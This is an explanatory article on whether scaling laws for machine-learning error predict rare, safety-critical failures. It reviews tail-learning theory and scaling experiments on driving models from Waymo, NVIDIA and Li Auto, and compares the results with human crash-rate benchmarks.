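# Do Scaling Laws Hold for Rare Failures in Safety-Critical Machine Learning?

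## What is a scaling law, and how reliable must a safety-critical system be?

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates a machine-learning model's error to its size, the amount of data it trains on, or the computing power (compute) used to train it. Scaling laws became well known in language modelling, where researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their errors, and use it to estimate the error of a much larger model. Each error on the curve is an average over all predictions in a large test set, and nearly all of those predictions are ordinary.

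Engineers have to judge a self-driving car or a robot by its failure rate rather than its average performance. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as per mile, per hour or per task. A car that holds its lane for a million miles and then hits a cyclist has a serious problem, even though its average performance is excellent. A large share of serious failures come from the tail, meaning the many situations that are each rare.

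An average can easily hide rare failures. Suppose one prediction in a million concerns an unusual hazard, and the probability a model gives to the correct outcome in those cases rises from 0.1% to 99.9%. In the error measure that language modellers use, the average falls by only about 0.000007, from a typical value near 2. A curve could therefore predict the average to three decimal places without showing whether the model handles the hazard. Whether rare failures fall in step with average error, more slowly, or hardly at all is a separate empirical question.

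### The power law and its floor

The usual formula is

L(X) = L∞ + aX^(−α)

where L is the error and X is whatever somebody is scaling up: training examples, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or compute. The constant a sets the height of the curve. The exponent α sets how fast error falls, and the smaller it is, the more X each reduction costs. L∞ is the floor, the level below which error does not fall however much X one adds.

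Researchers nearly always plot scaling laws on logarithmic axes. If the floor L∞ is zero, the formula becomes log L = log a − α log X, a straight line with slope −α, so every tenfold increase in X cuts the error by the same proportion. If the floor is above zero, the curve starts close to that straight line and then flattens. Its downward slope at any point is α(1 − L∞/L), so when the floor makes up half of the error, the curve falls half as steeply as the straight line.

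The two versions are hard to tell apart far above the floor, but they differ at low error, which is the range that matters for safety. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. The models' errors in predicting traffic followed a power law in compute, but with a visible bend, and a curve with an added constant fitted the points significantly better. The researchers could not tell whether the constant came from real unpredictability in how people drive, too little data, repeated passes over the same data, or a perception system that passed on only some of what its sensors picked up. A fitted floor applies to a particular set-up, and a better set-up may lower it.

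### The Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents

People still quote the numbers from two studies of language models. In one, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.076 in parameters, 0.095 in data and 0.050 in optimally allocated compute. These exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%. The formulas put no lower limit above zero on the loss, though Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

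Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and put the floor in. For N parameters and D tokens they fitted

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that even an ideal predictor would have. The N term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the D term is the extra loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. Most people call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test it.

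Kaplan's exponents describe the whole loss, while Chinchilla's describe only the part above the floor, so a Chinchilla exponent of 0.3 does not mean progress three times as fast as a Kaplan exponent of 0.1. For Chinchilla itself (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is floor, so no amount of data or parameters could halve it. The slope formula above partly reconciles the two studies. For a very large model, the Chinchilla fit implies a slope against data of about 0.12 at one billion tokens and 0.07 at 23 billion, on either side of Kaplan's 0.095. The agreement is only rough because the two teams used different text and training procedures.

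These numbers are less firm than the word "law" suggests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed the data behind the fit and got a substantially different formula. It found that the published formula described the reconstructed data poorly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the same form to runs on another body of text, with the two exponents constrained to be equal, and got 0.35 for both. Extrapolation is harder still. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which the Chinchilla formula matched the full set of runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the low-compute runs, it predicted the high-compute runs worse and worse as the gap in compute widened. The largest gap tested was a factor of 50.

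### The cost of one nine

Reliability engineers count in nines, where each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as from 99% to 99.9% success. If a failure rate followed a power law, X^(−α), with no floor, each additional nine would require multiplying X by 10^(1/α).

| Exponent α | Growth in input for one nine | Growth in input for three nines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
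| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 0.34 | about 870 times | about 670 million times |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^30 times |

Because α is in the denominator of an exponent, modest disagreements about its value become large disagreements about how much data is needed. Adding one more nine of reliability takes about 3,700 times the data with Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.28, but about 690 times with the refitted 0.35. Both figures far exceed the 50-fold gap over which the Chinchilla formula already predicted even average loss poorly.

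A floor increases the amount of data needed, and the increase is steepest near the floor. If a robot fails at 10% of its tasks, with a floor of 0.1% and an exponent of 0.5, getting to 1% takes about 121 times the original data, instead of the 100 times that the table gives. Getting to 0.2% takes about 9,800 times the original data. No amount of data is enough to get to 0.1%, because the curve approaches that level but never reaches it. Somebody who had only seen the failure rate fall from 10% to 1% would have had little warning of this.

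### How often human drivers crash

Human driving is the natural standard for a driverless car, but the rate to match depends on whether one counts crashes or deaths. Waymo publishes human benchmarks for crashes on ordinary streets alongside its own safety record, with data to June 2026. Waymo has an interest in the comparison, but it builds the benchmarks from state police records and mileage data and describes the method in detail. For deaths, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates a 2025 rate of 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026).

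| Outcome, human drivers | Per million miles | Average distance between events | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 265,000 miles | Waymo |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 620,000 miles | Waymo |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 4.8 million miles | Waymo |
| Death | 0.011 | 91 million miles | NHTSA |

The rate of any-injury crashes is about 340 times the rate of deaths, a difference of two and a half nines. That ratio is approximate because the rows measure slightly different things. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways and cover only the parts of five urban areas where its cars drive, while NHTSA covers every public road in the country. NHTSA also counts people killed, and one crash can kill several, so the rate of fatal crashes is somewhat lower than the figure in the table. Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported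 to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the any-injury row, using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but not in the airbag and serious-injury rows, so those rates may be too low.

The human benchmark also varies by place. Waymo's benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, a fourfold difference. "As safe as a human" therefore means little without an operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds or tasks in which a system is permitted to work. The national death rate has varied less over time. It peaked at 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 and fell to 1.10 in 2025, an improvement of about a tenth of a nine in four years. The latest estimate, for the first half of 2026, is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026).

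Human drivers avoid a serious-injury crash on about 99.99998% of miles. The number of nines depends on the unit, with more per second and fewer per trip, but a tenfold improvement adds one nine in any unit. A hypothetical driving system that has a serious-injury crash every 10,000 miles would need a 480-fold improvement to match human drivers, though most people would never notice the difference on a test ride. If its crash rate followed a power law in training data with an exponent of 1, that improvement would take 480 times the data. With an exponent of 0.5 it would take about 230,000 times the data, and with 0.34 about 75 million times.

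### Why an exponent does not carry over from one kind of error to another

That calculation rests on a big assumption, because its exponents, 0.5 and 0.34, are borrowed from other settings. Chinchilla's 0.34 describes how well a model predicts text, and we can't assume that crashes follow it, because the two measures count different things.

Many driving and robot models are trained by imitation learning to reproduce recorded human actions. Open-loop evaluation compares a model's predictions with recorded behaviour without letting it act. Closed-loop evaluation lets the model act, in simulation or in the world, so its errors affect the situations it encounters next. If a driving model steers slightly to the left in an open-loop test, its next prediction still starts from the human driver's recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the car stays to the left and may soon reach a position that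 no careful driver in the training data was ever in.

Baniodeh and colleagues used several of these measures side by side, which makes their definitions a good place to see the differences:

- Their prediction loss is cross-entropy again, computed on small steps of movement by cars, cyclists and pedestrians in place of words. It rewards a model for giving high probability to what people actually did.
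- Their main distance error, minADE, takes a set of predicted paths, keeps the one closest to the path that the road user really took, and averages the gap between them over time. A model gets full credit if one guess in the set is good, even if it ranked that guess last. The measure is also blind to consequences: half a metre off course may be harmless on an empty road and fatal beside a cyclist.
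- Their closed-loop measure counts failed 30-second simulated scenarios. A scenario fails if the model causes a collision, but also if it makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. Excessive caution and a crash each count as one failure.

The usual measure for robots is task success, the share of attempts that a robot completes. It depends on how many steps a task has. If a task takes 100 steps and each fails independently once in a thousand times, the robot fails at nearly one task in ten. A crash rate depends partly on other people. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a car that never makes a mistake would still have a crash rate above zero because other drivers run into it. The crash rate therefore also has a floor, but one unrelated to entropy.

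These measures may well improve together. Earlier studies that compared different driving models often found that good open-loop scores did not carry over to closed-loop driving, but Baniodeh and colleagues varied only scale and saw both improve. However, measures that improve together need not share an exponent. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to the excess loss (the prediction loss above its floor) raised to some power k. If the excess loss has exponent α, the failure rate has exponent kα. With α at 0.34, adding one nine, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes about 870 times as much input when k is 1, 30 times when k is 2, and 760,000 times when k is one half. The relation may not be a power law, and the failure rate may have its own floor.

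Theory does not yet give a value for k. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), explanations of why mean squared error follows a scaling law are hard to extend even to cross-entropy, which is also an average. So k has to be measured from observed failures, and serious crashes are scarce even in very large driving datasets. The training set that Baniodeh and colleagues used covers 5.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash at the benchmark rate.

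## Why might rare events be learned more slowly than common ones?

Serious crashes are too scarce for researchers to measure directly how fast rare failures decline as data grows, so several have studied the question theoretically. They assume that a few situations are common and most are rare, choose a learner simple enough to analyse, and work out how its error falls as it sees more examples. Their answers range from fairly slow to impractically slow, mostly because they make different assumptions about the total probability of rare situations and about whether training on one situation helps or disrupts what the model learns about another.

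### A learner that memorises

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses the simplest model. A learner meets situations one at a time, at random, and memorises the single correct response to each. If a situation comes up again, the learner gets it right. No situation resembles any other, so the learner fails on every new one, and its failure rate is the probability that the next situation is new.

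Write p_i for the probability of situation i. The learner has missed it in all n examples so far with probability (1 − p_i)^n, and it comes up next with probability p_i. Adding over all situations gives the expected failure rate:

E(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

The factor (1 − p_i)^n is nearly 0 for situations much more common than 1 in n and nearly 1 for situations much rarer than that. After n examples, the failure rate is therefore roughly the total probability of all situations rarer than 1 in n.

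To get a number, Hutter assumes a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common situation has probability proportional to i^(−β). The power β has to exceed 1 for the probabilities of an endless list to add up to one, and the closer it is to 1, the heavier the tail. The rest takes three steps, ignoring constants:

1. A situation's probability drops to 1/n at about rank n^(1/β). The learner has probably not met anything beyond that rank.
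2. The total probability beyond rank i is proportional to i^(−(β−1)).
3. Putting n^(1/β) in place of i gives E(n) ∝ n^(−(β−1)/β).

This is a scaling law with no floor and an exponent of (β−1)/β. (Hutter writes the Zipf power as α + 1 and uses β for the learning curve's exponent.) With β = 2, the exponent is 0.5, and each additional nine of reliability takes 100 times as much data. With β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and each additional nine takes 100,000 times as much. After a million examples, the learner fails about 0.07% of the time if β is 2 and about 7% of the time if β is 1.25.

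No single situation follows this power law. If a hazard has a probability of one in a million, the chance that the model hasn't encountered it is 37% after a million examples and 0.7% after five million. The hazard's contribution to the failure rate stays flat for a long time and then falls sharply. The smooth curve is the sum of many such drops at different times, so it can keep falling smoothly while the model has learned nothing about a particular hazard.

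The power law also requires an unlimited number of possible situations. If the number is finite, the error eventually falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. If β is 2 and only 1,000 situations exist, the rarest has a probability of about one in 1.6 million, and failures nearly disappear after several million examples. Hutter saw early signs of this in the first 20,469 words of a book, where a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first but the error later fell faster than the fit. This is an argument for a narrow operating domain, provided that the domain actually reduces the number of possible situations.

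*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tests the link between tails and exponents in real models, using a formula closely related to Hutter's. It builds on a classic result by Good and Karlin that the total share of items appearing exactly once in a sample shrinks with the same exponent as in Hutter's formula. In the paper's simplified account, a language model starts to go wrong when it generates a word it saw only once in training, because that word then becomes part of its input. This is similar to a car drifting into a position that no driver in its training data was ever in. The paper measures the resulting gap between a model's uncertainty over its own text and its loss on human text, in models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

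For computer code, where the researchers measured a Zipf power of 1.5, the formula predicts that the gap shrinks with an exponent of 0.33, and they observed about 0.3. For two collections of ordinary text, with Zipf powers near 1, it predicts almost no improvement, and they observed an exponent of about 0.05. These results are encouraging for the theory but cover only three datasets. The researchers also varied the size of the model, not the amount of data directly, and they say the relationship needs testing on more datasets.

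### Noise from ordinary driving

Hutter's learner needs to see a rare case only once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that a neural network needs far more examples. Both work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that noise from common situations drowns out what a network should learn from rare ones. The noise comes from common situations that have several good answers. For example, a driver can often pass an obstacle on either side, but a recording shows only the side the driver chose. Suppose a network trained by imitation learning already gives each side its correct probability of 50%. Every new recording still differs from that prediction, so training shifts the network's weights slightly towards the side the driver took. These shifts cancel on average, but over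 any finite stretch of training they leave some noise in the weights.

They make the claim precise with an artificial dataset and a small network:

- In 90% of examples, the input is one common scene with some random variation. Its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, like the choice of side.
- The other 10% are rare situations with Zipf-distributed probabilities. They come in groups. Each input is a point in a space of d dimensions, and members of a group share one direction in that space while each also has a smaller component in a direction of its own. Every rare situation has a fixed label, which may be chosen arbitrarily.
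- The network has one hidden layer. Each unit in it computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds a threshold, or zero if it falls short.

The network is large enough to have a good set of weights. One hidden unit can serve each group, giving an output of 1.5 for members labelled +1, 0.5 for members labelled −1, and zero for everything else. One more unit handles the common scene, for which the network predicts 50–50. The open question is how long training takes to find these weights.

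Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each example in the direction that would have reduced the error on that example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua follow a single weight, the one that connects a group's hidden unit to the private direction of one rare situation with probability p:

1. In T training steps, the rare situation turns up about pT times. It pushes the weight the same way every time, so the signal grows as pT.
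2. The common scene turns up in most steps and pushes in a random direction. Only about 1/√d of each push falls on this particular weight. Random pushes add up like the steps of a random walk, in proportion to the square root of their number, so the noise grows as √(T/d).
3. The signal-to-noise ratio is pT divided by √(T/d), which is p√(Td).
4. The network learns the rare situation reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which takes about 1/(dp²) steps.

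A situation that is ten times rarer takes Hutter's learner ten times as long to learn, but it takes this network a hundred times as long. After T steps, the network has learned only the situations with a probability above about 1/√(Td). Using that threshold in Hutter's derivation gives an error proportional to T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), where the exponent is half of Hutter's.

| Zipf power β | Exponent, memorising learner | Data for one nine | Exponent with gradient noise | Data for one nine |
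|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 times | 0.25 | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1,000 times | 0.17 | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 100,000 times | 0.1 | 10 billion times |

Because of the d in the formula, noise adds a delay only for situations rarer than one in d. With 1,000 dimensions, a one-in-a-million situation takes about a billion steps, a thousand times longer than the wait for a first sighting. For a one-in-a-hundred situation, the formula gives ten steps, which is less than the wait for a first sighting, so noise adds no delay. Many dangerous situations on the road are much rarer than one in d.

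### Does the noise argument hold up?

The empirical half of the argument is weak. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the Chinchilla law has an exponent below 0.1, which is closer to Kaplan's exponents for the whole loss than to Chinchilla's 0.28 for data. A hundredfold cut in error takes 10^20 times the data at an exponent of 0.1, the figure in their Mobileye post, but about 14 million times the data at 0.28. Both calculations also assume that an exponent measured on loss applies to failures, and the post offers no evidence for this.

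Matching a measured exponent would prove little, because β is free to vary. Both formulas can give an exponent of 0.1, the halved formula when β is 1.25 and Hutter's when β is 1.11. Both can also give Chinchilla's 0.28, with a β of 2.27 in the halved formula and 1.39 in Hutter's. Distinguishing the formulas would require measuring β separately. For text, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take β = 2 as typical, whereas Cao and colleagues measured 0.92 and 1.11 from word frequencies.

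The theoretical half also has a gap, in the second of the four steps, where noise accumulates throughout training. A hidden unit of this kind gets no gradient from an input for which it outputs zero, so that input cannot change its weights. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, the units for rare groups all output zero on the common scene. Once training has brought a unit close to that state, ambiguous common examples no longer change its weights, and the random walk stops. The noise would keep growing as √T only if the units stayed active on common inputs, which the post does not show.

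Real networks are unlikely to separate rare cases from common ones so cleanly. Most of their weights are used for many kinds of input, so some noise probably keeps reaching the weights that matter for rare cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that the effect is larger in deep networks than in their small one because it compounds from layer to layer, but they don't calculate it for deep networks.

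They also describe the slowness as a set of "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which is too strong. The rare situations in their dataset have fixed labels, so Hutter's memorising learner, given the same examples, would learn each one the first time it appeared. The data contains the information needed, and the slowness comes from training this network with SGD. In Hutter's model, ambiguous labels add an error floor and a separate error term that shrinks as 1/n for squared error, but they don't change the Zipf exponent. His learner keeps a separate entry for every situation, so ambiguity about one doesn't affect what it learns about another. Ambiguity can therefore halve the exponent only if the ambiguous and rare cases also share weights.

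The two standard ways to reduce gradient noise are to use larger batches and to lower the learning rate during training. With a batch of B examples, SGD averages their gradients before each step. By the post's formula, this cuts the number of steps by a factor of B, but each step uses B examples, so the amount of data needed stays the same. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not discuss lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If noise accumulated as a pure random walk, lowering the rate would not help, because it would shrink the later signal along with the later noise.

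The result changes if the noise settles at a steady level, as it does in a model that Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) solved mathematically and checked by simulation in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*. Their network has a single layer, sees each example once, and learns from unambiguous labels. At a constant learning rate, its error falls with an exponent of 1/3. If the learning rate falls over time t as t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the exponent rises to (2 + γ)/6, which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. Larger batches lowered the error in their simulations but did not change the exponent.

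Kühn and colleagues also estimated the exponent for the total error when tasks follow a Zipf distribution and a separate part of the network handles each task. They got 1/3 or (β−1)/β, whichever is smaller. For β = 1.25 that gives 0.2, the same as Hutter's learner and twice what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua predict. The estimate doesn't refute their prediction, because it is for clean labels and tasks that share no weights. But it agrees with Hutter's result that the halving of the exponent depends on interference between situations.

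In their model, lowering the learning rate makes the error fall faster but the loss fall more slowly. With γ = 0.5, the exponent is about 0.42 for the error and 0.17 for the loss, so an estimate of the failure rate based on the loss curve would be far too pessimistic.

How slowly a model learns rare classes also depends on the training algorithm. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) reports that plain SGD makes slow progress on rare classes, including in image datasets altered to have a heavy tail. Adam, a common alternative that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, does better, and SGD improves when rare classes are weighted more heavily. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) analyses the same kind of imbalance in a simplified language model trained with a method that uses only the sign of each gradient component.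 These results support the claim that SGD learns rare classes slowly, but they also suggest that an exponent derived for plain SGD may not apply to systems trained in other ways.

Mobileye sells driving systems, so it has a commercial stake in the conclusion. On the same day, it published a companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), which promotes its own remedy, scenario boosting. The post describes the noise result as rigorously proved, although the published appendix is closer to an order-of-magnitude estimate and includes no simulation of the network. The appendix identifies a plausible way for common data to slow the learning of rare cases, but the halved exponent needs testing before anyone uses it to forecast how much data a driverless car requires.

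### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng make a more general version of the noise argument in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), without relying on the special network or the Zipf distribution. Training can only estimate the true gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, by averaging over a sample of data. If the sample is almost entirely uneventful driving, very little of it contains information about how to handle an imminent crash.

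Their theorem compares two ways of making the estimate. One averages the gradient over all n examples. The other replaces the gradient of every ordinary example with zero before averaging, so that only safety-critical examples count. Suppose that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the true gradient, and that the typical squared size of a gradient is the same for ordinary and critical examples. Both estimates are then correct on average, but if critical examples make up a share ρ of the data, the variance of the plain average is at least 1/ρ times as large. For a share of one in a million, that is a factor of at least a million. (Liu and Feng call this growth exponential, but only because they define rarity as the number of zeros, −log₁₀ρ. In ρ itself it is a simple inverse.)

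Since only a share ρ of the examples contributes, the true gradient is proportional to ρ. The number of examples must therefore grow as 1/ρ² for the noise in the plain average to fall below the signal. With the ordinary examples set to zero, the number needs to grow only as 1/ρ. This is the same jump from linear to quadratic growth as in the Mobileye result, but it requires no assumption about hidden units.

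The two assumptions are hard to reconcile. The average gradient from ordinary driving is close to zero late in training, when the model has already learned ordinary driving, but Liu and Feng defend equal gradient sizes mainly for the start of training, when the weights are still random. Late in training, a model that predicts ordinary driving confidently and correctly gets small individual gradients from it, so the noise should fade. But if ordinary driving is ambiguous, the individual gradients stay large while their average is zero. The ambiguity that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe would therefore make the curse persist late in training. Liu and Feng do say that neither assumption has to hold exactly.

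The word "curse" fits better when a system learns from its own driving, because the safer it gets, the fewer dangerous events it produces to learn from. If the system becomes ten times safer, these events become ten times as rare. By the calculation above, learning from them then takes ten times as much driving if engineers can pick out every critical moment, and a hundred times as much if they train on everything. In perception, according to Liu and Feng, the ratio of ordinary to critical data often exceeds a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing datasets usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

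Picking out critical moments is harder than collecting crashes. Liu and Feng explain in a 2022 preprint that near misses must be included too, so that the model can compare what led to a crash with what avoided one. Much of a crash recording may also be useless, since nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds. But near misses are more common than crashes, so the useful share of the data, though still small, is larger than crash statistics suggest.

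### Do models have to see every rare situation?

All of these slow exponents come from models in which learning about one rare situation doesn't help with another. Hutter's learner makes no use of similarity between situations. The rare labels in the Mobileye construction can be chosen at random, so knowing one doesn't help predict another, and Kühn and colleagues give every task an unrelated rule. The main reply to the pessimists is that in driving, what a car learns from one situation can help in another. A car that has learned not to hit people, and to recognise them in many postures, may be able to avoid a fallen motorcyclist without having trained on a recording of one.

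Liu and Feng list better generalisation and reasoning as one way to overcome the curse. They note that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. A hundred hours at 30 miles per hour is about 3,000 miles, while human drivers average 4.8 million miles between serious-injury crashes on Waymo's benchmark. Nearly all of them reach that level without having practised a serious crash. But people have spent many years seeing, moving and predicting one another before their first driving lesson, so a fair comparison should also count whatever a machine learned before it saw any driving data.

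Under the same formulas, sharing knowledge across situations could reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose that 1,000 situations, each with a probability of one in a billion, all require the same knowledge. Together they have a probability of one in a million. If the data needed grows as 1/p, sharing reduces it to a thousandth. If it grows as 1/p², as the noise argument implies, sharing reduces it to a millionth.

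Whether sharing also changes the exponent depends on how situations are grouped into categories. If every thousand neighbouring situations in the ranking collapse into one category, the categories still follow a Zipf distribution with the same β, and only the constant improves. The gain is greater if the categories get larger further down the tail. If each category covers twice as many situations as the one before it, for example, the categories' probabilities fall exponentially, and Hutter's model gives an exponent of 1 whatever the value of β. One more nine of reliability would then take 10 times the data, compared with 100,000 times for β = 1.25 without sharing.

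Hutter discusses categories of this kind but warns that a real model forms them as it learns, so they change with the amount of data and his analysis no longer strictly applies. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) similarly argues that existing theories of learning curves rely on approximations too limited to explain the success of modern language and vision models.

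But sharing can also do harm, because a network may rely on a feature that works in common situations and fails in rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a model that decides whether to stop or go based on what the surrounding cars do, rather than why they do it. It would score well in ordinary traffic, but at an empty junction, or behind a driver who runs a red light, it would make the wrong decision with high confidence. More ordinary data would only strengthen its reliance on the other cars. Sharing therefore helps with rare situations that are new combinations of familiar things, but much less with those in which the usual rule is wrong.

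### When rare situations are also the serious ones

So far, each situation has counted in proportion to how often it occurs. For safety it should also count in proportion to the harm it does. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, set out a version of the memorising model that separates the two. The frequency of the i-th situation falls as i^(−β), as before, but the error that remains until the model learns it falls as i^(−w), where w can differ from β. (Zhao and Ren write ζ for the frequency power and β for the importance power.) The same steps as in Hutter's derivation now give an exponent of

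(w − 1)/β

The model has still learned everything down to rank n^(1/β), but the remaining error beyond that rank now depends on w. If importance is just frequency, w equals β and the exponent is the same as Hutter's.

If β = 2 and severity grows as the square root of rank, so that rarer situations are more dangerous, then w is 1.5, because expected harm is frequency times severity. As data grows, the number of failures falls with an exponent of 0.5, and the harm from them falls with an exponent of 0.25. A tenfold cut in failures therefore takes 100 times the data, while a tenfold cut in harm takes 10,000 times. The learner is the same in both cases, so loss, minor collisions and deaths can have three different exponents in the same system simply because they measure different things.

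Rarer events could also be less severe. Most very rare events may be harmless, like an unusual billboard or a strangely painted van. If severity is inversely proportional to the square root of rank, then w is 2.5 and harm falls with an exponent of 0.75, faster than the number of failures.

At the other extreme, if severity grows in direct proportion to rank, w is 1 and the formula fails because the expected harm over an endless list of situations is infinite. As Zhao and Ren note, the model then needs either a finite list or a different tail. Their formula also assumes that seeing a situation once is enough to learn it and that examples are independent. Successive frames of a driving recording are not independent, so a million frames contain far fewer than a million independent examples. Neither they nor the other theorists measured β or w for driving, and without those values the formulas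 cannot be used to calculate how much data a driverless car needs.

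## Do driving models keep improving as data and compute grow?

Researchers can get around these missing values by measuring the learning curve directly, training a series of driving models on more and more data and testing each one. Teams at Waymo, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto have done this with company-sized datasets. In all three experiments, open-loop error fell as the scale grew. In closed-loop simulation, failures kept falling at Waymo, but the gains at NVIDIA and Li Auto slowed or stopped early.

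### The three experiments

At Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model receives a map, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions, speeds and sizes of nearby road users over the past five seconds, rather than camera images. It uses these to predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The team set seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest, and looked for the best model size at each.

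In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA varied the amount of data instead, using ten datasets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. Their model is end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns camera images into a planned path. In the main experiments, it planned the next three seconds using the car's current motion, a command such as "turn" and one front-camera image, without access to earlier images.

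Li Auto and its academic partners had the largest end-to-end dataset of the three. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained their model on datasets of 10,000 to 4 million driving recordings. The full set contains about 30,000 hours, an average of 27 seconds per recording. The model uses seven cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) to plan six seconds ahead.

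| | Baniodeh and colleagues | Naumann and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Waymo | NVIDIA | Li Auto |
| What grew | Compute, over 100-fold | Data, 512-fold | Data, 400-fold |
| Model's view of the road | List of road users, map, traffic lights | One camera image | Seven cameras and lidar |
| Closed-loop test | 30-second scenarios with traffic | Two highway scenes with little traffic | 100 scenes rebuilt from recordings |
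| Closed-loop result | Failures kept falling | No gain after 256 hours | Safety gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings |

### Open-loop error falls towards a floor

Zheng and colleagues fitted a power law to the average distance between predicted and recorded paths, and got an exponent of 0.188. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold would require about 210,000 times as much data. The fit uses only five models and includes no term for a minimum error, so it cannot show whether the error would level off with more data.

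Naumann and colleagues tried four formulas and chose between them by how well each one extrapolated. They measured the gap between the predicted and the actual position at the end of the three seconds. For all driving together, the best formula was a power law with an exponent of about 0.40 and a floor at 54% of the largest error, the one at 16 hours. They also fitted the main manoeuvres separately:

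| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Exponent | Floor, as a share of the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.41 | 55% |
| Lane change | 3% | 0.35 | 64% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 0.11 (different formula) | about 58% |

For turns, the best fit for the error was 1.365 × (1/x + 0.0004)^0.110, where x is the number of hours. This behaves like a power law with an exponent of 0.11 while x is well below 2,500, then levels off as 1/x becomes small compared with 0.0004.

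Performance on lane changes, the rarest of the three manoeuvres, improved least. On the fitted curves, 512 times as much data cut lane-change error by about 30%, compared with 42% for lane keeping. Rarity may not be the reason, because a driver who wants to change lanes can often do it now or five seconds from now, so even an ideal model would often get the timing wrong.

At 8,192 hours, the floor made up about 93% of the remaining error for all driving, so on this fit more data could reduce the error by at most about 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement about 29,000, and a 5% improvement about 273,000, which is 33 times the data they had.

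NVIDIA's exponent of 0.40 can't be compared directly with Li Auto's 0.188 because only NVIDIA's fit includes an error floor. By the slope formula, NVIDIA's total error was falling with an exponent of about 0.18 at 16 hours and only about 0.03 at 8,192 hours.

Even these large estimates may be too low. Naumann and colleagues first tested their method by fitting the curves to datasets of up to 2,048 hours and predicting how much data larger gains would take. For all driving, the fit predicted 4,793 hours for an error that actually took 8,192. For turns, it predicted 2,789 hours, about a third of the true figure. One estimate for lane changes was too high, at 10,000 hours instead of 8,192. These tests extrapolated by a factor of four at most, while the estimate for a 5% improvement extrapolates by a factor of 34.

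But the model probably caused part of the error floor. When Naumann and colleagues used a larger image network, which raised the total from 18.4 million to 31.5 million parameters, the model matched the smaller version's best error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller version needed. For lane changes, it needed 78% less.

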